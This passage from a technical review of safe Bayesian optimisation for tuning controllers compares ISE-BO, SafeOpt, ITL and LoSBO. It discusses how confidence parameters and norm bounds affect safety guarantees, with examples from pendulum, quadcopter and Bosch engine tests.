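The test most like a real machine was a simulated Furuta pendulum, in which a motor-driven horizontal arm must balance a rod upright. The team tuned two of the controller's four gains. The objective rewarded low movement and effort, and the constraint limited how far the rod strayed from upright over a run. Across 30 random seeds, ISE-BO and SafeOpt again did about equally well, and both were faster than confined MES.

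ISE-BO thus had an advantage where SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant was badly chosen or where noise levels differed and were known. It found the optimum no faster on the random functions and the pendulum. The preprint's abstract claimed "improved" data-efficiency, but the more cautious journal abstract omits that word. The journal abstract also replaces "the safe optimum" with "reachable safe optimum", which fits the theorems better.

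### A rival that explores only where it might pay

Hübotter and Treven's team at ETH Zurich, which included Andreas Krause, independently developed ITL (information-based transductive learning) at the same time. "Transductive" means that ITL learns about chosen targets instead of the whole function. In safe tuning, the targets are all the settings that could still be both safe and optimal. A setting could be safe if its upper confidence bound for f is at least zero, and it could be optimal if its upper bound for g is at least as high as the highest lower bound for g in the safe set. ITL then tests the safe setting whose result should reveal the most about the values at all the targets together.

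Suppose a known safe setting has a performance of at least 5, and a region not yet certified as safe could reach at most 3. ISE-BO may still use trials to find out whether that region is safe. ITL excludes the region from its targets, although it may test points there if they are safe and informative about other places. VTL, a variant of ITL, minimises the sum of the remaining variances at the targets.

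Hübotter and colleagues proved that every trial is safe with high probability and that ITL eventually comes within any chosen ε of the best reachable value, provided that safe trials can reduce the uncertainty about the targets as far as theory allows. They extended the theory to continuous ranges but ran their experiments on lists of 500 settings in one dimension, 2,500 in two and 2,000 along each line in four. Bottero and colleagues instead searched over continuous settings and proved convergence for finite lists.

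The ETH team tested ITL and VTL against both Bosch methods. One task was to find the best view of a coral reef from an island without stepping into the sea. The reef lay to the north-east, but ISE did much worse because it ignores the objective and explored towards every coast. ISE-BO does consider the objective, but it still underperformed there. It also performed poorly on a one-dimensional task whose main difficulty was enlarging the safe set, and it didn't beat ITL or VTL on any of the three tasks. The team criticised ISE-BO for expanding the safe set in directions that can't contain the optimum. This criticism explains the island result better than the one-dimensional one, where finding the optimum depended on expansion.

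In the third task, a simulated quadcopter with four control parameters had to fly to a target while staying at least half a metre above the ground. ITL and VTL caused no violations in 25 runs. An optimiser allowed to test unsafe settings caused an average of 1.6 violations in its first 50 trials.

These results favour ITL, but its developers designed the two synthetic tasks to expose weaknesses in existing methods, and they averaged the results on those tasks over only ten runs. The Bosch preprint discusses ITL but does not test against it. The ETH comparison appears to be the only one so far between ISE-BO and another recent method.

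Later work has mostly continued to use SafeOpt as the standard. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026), which tunes machines by comparing pairs of results and learning from crashes, uses SafeOpt as its safe baseline, with the line-based version for problems with more than three dimensions. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, lists uses of SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors, rotational drives, a Furuta pendulum and legged robots.

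## What the guarantees require on real machines (2017 to 2026)

ISE and ISE-BO choose their trials differently from SafeOpt, but their safety guarantee requires the same assumptions. The engineer must have a safe seed, a kernel that suits the safety constraint, a limit on the measurement noise, and an upper bound on the constraint's RKHS norm, which measures how irregular a function is relative to the kernel. The norm bound is the hardest to obtain, and the confidence multiplier β depends on it.

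### How large β has to be

For their safety proof, Bottero and colleagues used a formula that Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Aditya Gopalan derived in 2017:

β = B + R√(2(ln(e/δ) + γ))

B is the bound on the RKHS norm. R limits the noise by requiring that large errors be no more likely than the formula allows for noise of size R. As before, δ is the accepted failure probability and γ is the most information the trials can give. e is the base of the natural logarithm.

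Suppose that B = 2, R = 0.2, δ = 0.01 and γ = 10. Then ln(e/δ) is 5.6, the square root is 5.59, and β is about 3.1. Making the failure probability δ ten times smaller would raise β only to 3.2, but doubling B would raise it to 5.1. The norm bound B therefore affects β far more than the engineer's choice of safety level does.

A larger β slows exploration. In the earlier example with a single trial at the seed, the nearer setting passes the test at β = 2, where its lower bound is 0.29, but fails at β = 3.1, where the bound drops to −0.08. The 2022 simulations used β = 2, which the formula cannot produce if B is 2 or more. In 2024 the team conceded that the norm is "in general difficult to estimate in practice" and that practitioners usually set β to a constant.

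The difficulty is that the norm has no direct physical meaning. Take a function that equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another, and a kernel with a prior variance of 1. The smallest possible norm is √(2/(1 − k)), where k is the kernel value between the two settings. This minimum is 1.4 if k is 0 (unrelated settings), 3.2 if k is 0.8, and 6.3 if k is 0.95. The norm is therefore large when the function changes a lot between settings that are close under the kernel. Even perfect measurements give only a lower bound on the norm, because the function may also vary between the tested settings.

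### Safe trials and safe runs

The usual argument for β = 2 relies on the 2.3% risk mentioned earlier for a setting that only just passes the test. That figure is based on f being a random draw from the GP, and it applies to one setting at one moment. In the theorem, f is fixed but unknown, and δ covers the whole run.

Small risks add up over a run. If each of 100 trials had an independent 2.3% chance of being unsafe, about 90% of runs would contain an unsafe trial. Real runs do much better because most trials have a wider safety margin. In the largest ISE comparison, 0.04% of trials were unsafe, or about four in 10,000, so at most four of the 100 runs contained one.

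That result also suggests that the formula can set β far too high when the GP describes the function well. A function sampled from a GP at N settings has a squared norm that averages N, so a sample at 100 settings has a norm of about 10. The formula would then set β above 10, although a β of 2 rarely failed.

In the 2024 definition, a setting that passes the test once stays in the safe set. This is harmless as long as the confidence intervals hold throughout the run, as the theorem guarantees. But if β is chosen by rule of thumb, a setting certified by mistake stays available even after later trials push its lower bound below zero.

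### What went wrong at β = 2

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University examined how much this matters in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). Every implementation of SafeOpt-type methods they knew of chose β by a rule of thumb. Berkenkamp set β to 2 in his drone work, and later robot studies used 3 or 4. They argued that using a rule of thumb invalidates the guarantee, and that engineers can't find a good β by trial and error because β is supposed to prevent those errors.

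They first generated 100 one-dimensional functions with a norm of 10 and fitted a GP to each of 10,000 random data sets per function. With β = 2, the function left the confidence interval somewhere in 27% of the data sets on average. This rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so the interval was much less reliable for some functions than for others.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. They compared β = 2 with a newer version of the formula, which replaces γ with a quantity computed from the settings actually tested. They also included their own method, LoSBO, in the comparison.

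| Method | Runs that did not start | Unsafe runs, average over functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Formula, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

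The paper stresses a figure of 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000, which comes from the worst of the 100 functions. The average of about 4% is no higher than the upper limit for ISE's own simulations. But Bottero and colleagues ran each method only once per function, so their averages could not show whether failures are concentrated on certain functions. An engineer has only one machine, and it may be one of the bad cases. The guarantee should hold for every function within the norm bound, so it has to be judged by the worst one.

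With the correct norm bound, no runs were unsafe, but almost a third never started exploring. Doubling the bound as a precaution raised that share to two thirds. According to Fiedler and colleagues, no known method derives a numerical norm bound from realistic engineering knowledge except in trivial cases. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) makes the same point for control engineers.

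A wrong kernel also causes trouble, even when β comes from a formula. If the length-scale in the earlier example were twice as long, the farther setting's kernel value with the seed would rise from 0.8 to 0.95. Its lower bound would rise from −0.42 to 0.26, and the setting would join the safe set without any new measurement. The Aachen team tested a length-scale four times too long and again found many unsafe runs. The exact rate is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. It gives 12.57% for all runs but only 943 in 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function, whose rate can't be lower than the average.

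### A return to the Lipschitz constant

LoSBO brings back the Lipschitz constant L, which the Bosch team had worked to remove. It also needs a limit E on the size of any measurement error. After a result y at x, LoSBO certifies every setting x′ that satisfies

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0

If y is 0.5, E is 0.1 and L is 2, the true value at x is at least 0.4. It can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every setting within 0.2 of x is safe. This guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are correct. The GP only helps decide which safe setting to test next, so a bad kernel or β can waste trials but can't make them unsafe.

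The Aachen team preferred L to the norm because L is easy to interpret as the function's steepest slope, and control engineers have long worked with such limits. The Bosch team objected that engineers rarely know L and that a poor value hampers exploration. These objections were partly about choosing the next trial, the step from which Bottero and colleagues removed L, while the Aachen team used L in the certification itself.

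LoSBO can explore slowly where a function is flat, as the Bosch team's curve f(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05 shows. If the range starts at x = 0, the steepest slope is 1, so L must be at least 1. On the flat right side, where f is about 0.05, a trial can certify at most about 0.05 of new ground, even without noise, so advancing by one unit takes around 20 trials. A GP can model the curve as flat there and combine several noisy results, whereas LoSBO applies the steepest slope everywhere and uses each result separately.

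LoSBO's perfect record also depended on information that engineers lack. To set L, the team computed the steepest slope of the true function and added 10%, according to the preprint of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They rejected estimating L during the run because the trials needed to estimate it would already have to be safe. They also had no proof that LoSBO explores everything it could reach, and suspected that it does not on some unusual functions.

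The team proposed LoS-GP-UCB for problems with more parameters. Its safe set is a collection of balls around the tested settings, and it searches for the most promising setting in each ball by gradient ascent. Like ISE, it needs no grid. The team ran it in up to ten dimensions, but in the higher-dimensional tests they compared it only with random search.

ISE's rule for choosing trials doesn't depend on how the settings were certified as safe, so ISE could also work inside LoSBO's safe set. The combination would have LoSBO's safety guarantee but lose the Bosch team's convergence theorems, which assume that the settings are certified using the GP.

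### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers kept the norm and tried to estimate it. *PACSBO* (2024) presents an algorithm that updates its estimate from the trials and assumes only that the constraint has a finite norm under the chosen kernel. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) proved that the resulting tuning algorithm is safe with high probability, whereas earlier work had offered statistical guarantees only for the estimate. In reply to the Lipschitz approach, Tokmak and colleagues argued that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm.

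Both approaches are limited because no finite set of trials can rule out a narrow dip between the tested settings. Such a dip could make the function unsafe there and would increase both its norm and its steepest slope. Every estimate of these quantities therefore needs a further assumption that the untested settings resemble the tested ones. The methods replace a number the engineer has to supply with an assumption that may be easier to accept.

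### Tests on engines at Bosch

Bosch engineers had run into several of these problems before ISE existed. In *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System*, presented at a 2016 conference, Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues applied the 2015 method of Schreiter and colleagues to a petrol engine. They described this as the algorithm's first evaluation on a real system. Schillinger worked at Bosch Engineering, and his co-authors, who did not include Berkenkamp, came from there, Robert Bosch GmbH and the University of Siegen.

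The team wanted to learn how engine speed and the fuel pump's setting determine the pressure in the rail, the pipe that feeds the injectors. The pressure p must not exceed a maximum p_max, so they defined the safety constraint as 1 − p/p_max, which reaches zero at the limit. They tested the method in simulation and on a vehicle, and had to change it in several ways.

The original method assumed that the length-scales were known. Learning them during the run is risky, because a few early measurements can suggest a length-scale that is too long. The team therefore fixed each length-scale of the safety model at a quarter of the input's range for the first five steps. They then capped it at a quarter of the range until they had 10 measurements and at half until they had 20. They chose these limits by judgement. Engineers would normally model such a system with about 25 measurements, so the caps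 would apply during most of such a run.

An engine also can't jump from one setting to another, because its speed changes gradually and an abrupt change can make the pressure overshoot. The team returned to a known safe point between trials and checked several points along the path to the next setting. The theorems for SafeOpt and ISE treat each trial as a single point, so they don't cover the path between trials.

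The engine had protection besides the GP, since automation systems on such test rigs usually step in before a limit is exceeded. An attempted unsafe trial then wastes time, strains the engine and may trigger an emergency shutdown, but it won't necessarily destroy anything. A few unsafe trials per hundred are therefore more tolerable than they would be on a drone.

In 2017 Schillinger and others used simulation to compare two approaches to tuning a PI controller, which computes its output from the current error and the accumulated error. The approaches were safe active learning, which aims to model the system, and safe Bayesian optimisation, which aims to find the best controller. Schillinger's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments*, returned to the comparison and applied it to the fuel system. One of the thesis's strategies for measuring changing engine conditions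 adds a supervising controller, which switches on when a measured or predicted output gets too close to its limit. This safeguard doesn't depend on choosing the right test points.

Later Bosch research dealt with the paths themselves. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong planned whole sequences of inputs rather than single settings (*Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*). Checking that such a sequence is safe at every moment normally takes many random draws from the GP. Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues derived a provable bound that needs far fewer draws and validated their method on a real engine example (*Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, 2024).

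The engine work supports the wider approach of exploring with a GP and a safety limit, but did not use ISE or ISE-BO, which the Bosch team had tested only in simulation by 2024. In the abstract of the 2026 article, Bottero and colleagues refer only to "empirical evaluations" and mention no physical machine.

### Berkenkamp's other Bosch papers and patents

Some of Berkenkamp's other work at Bosch addresses practical obstacles to learning on machines, mainly the shortage of data. *Transfer Learning with Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (2022), with Petru Tighineanu as first author, reuses results from earlier tuning tasks. It models a new task as the prediction from earlier tasks plus a correction, each with its own GP. The team developed a version of this model with a complexity between those of existing versions. Data from earlier tasks could help an engineer choose a kernel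 for a safety constraint, but could also create false confidence if the new machine differs from the old ones.

In *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lukas Fröhlich, Berkenkamp and others used recorded data to correct a learned model of a machine. If the model predicts a position of 1.0 where the recording shows 1.2, the method adds 0.2 to the model's prediction at that time step. The corrected model reproduces what happened when given the recorded actions, and uses the learned model only to predict the effect of different actions. On simulated robots, this correction improved an existing model-based method.

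*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023), by Carlos Luis, Bottero, Berkenkamp and others, estimates how uncertain a prediction of long-run reward is when the model of the machine is uncertain. An earlier method gave only an upper limit on the variance of this prediction. The team derived an equation whose solution converges to the variance itself, and their sharper estimates helped simulated systems learn from fewer trials. None of the three papers guarantees that trials will be safe.

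The patents give some indication of intended uses. In September 2024 Bosch received the driving-dynamics patent mentioned earlier, which an online index lists under Andreas Doerr's name. Two more patents, granted in early 2025, concern robot learning and the control of physical systems. The entry closest to ISE is an application published in January 2024, "Constrained controlling of a computer-controlled system", which lists Bottero. The title and Bottero's name suggest that it covers the safe-exploration work, but neither an application nor a granted patent is evidence that Bosch uses the method in a product.
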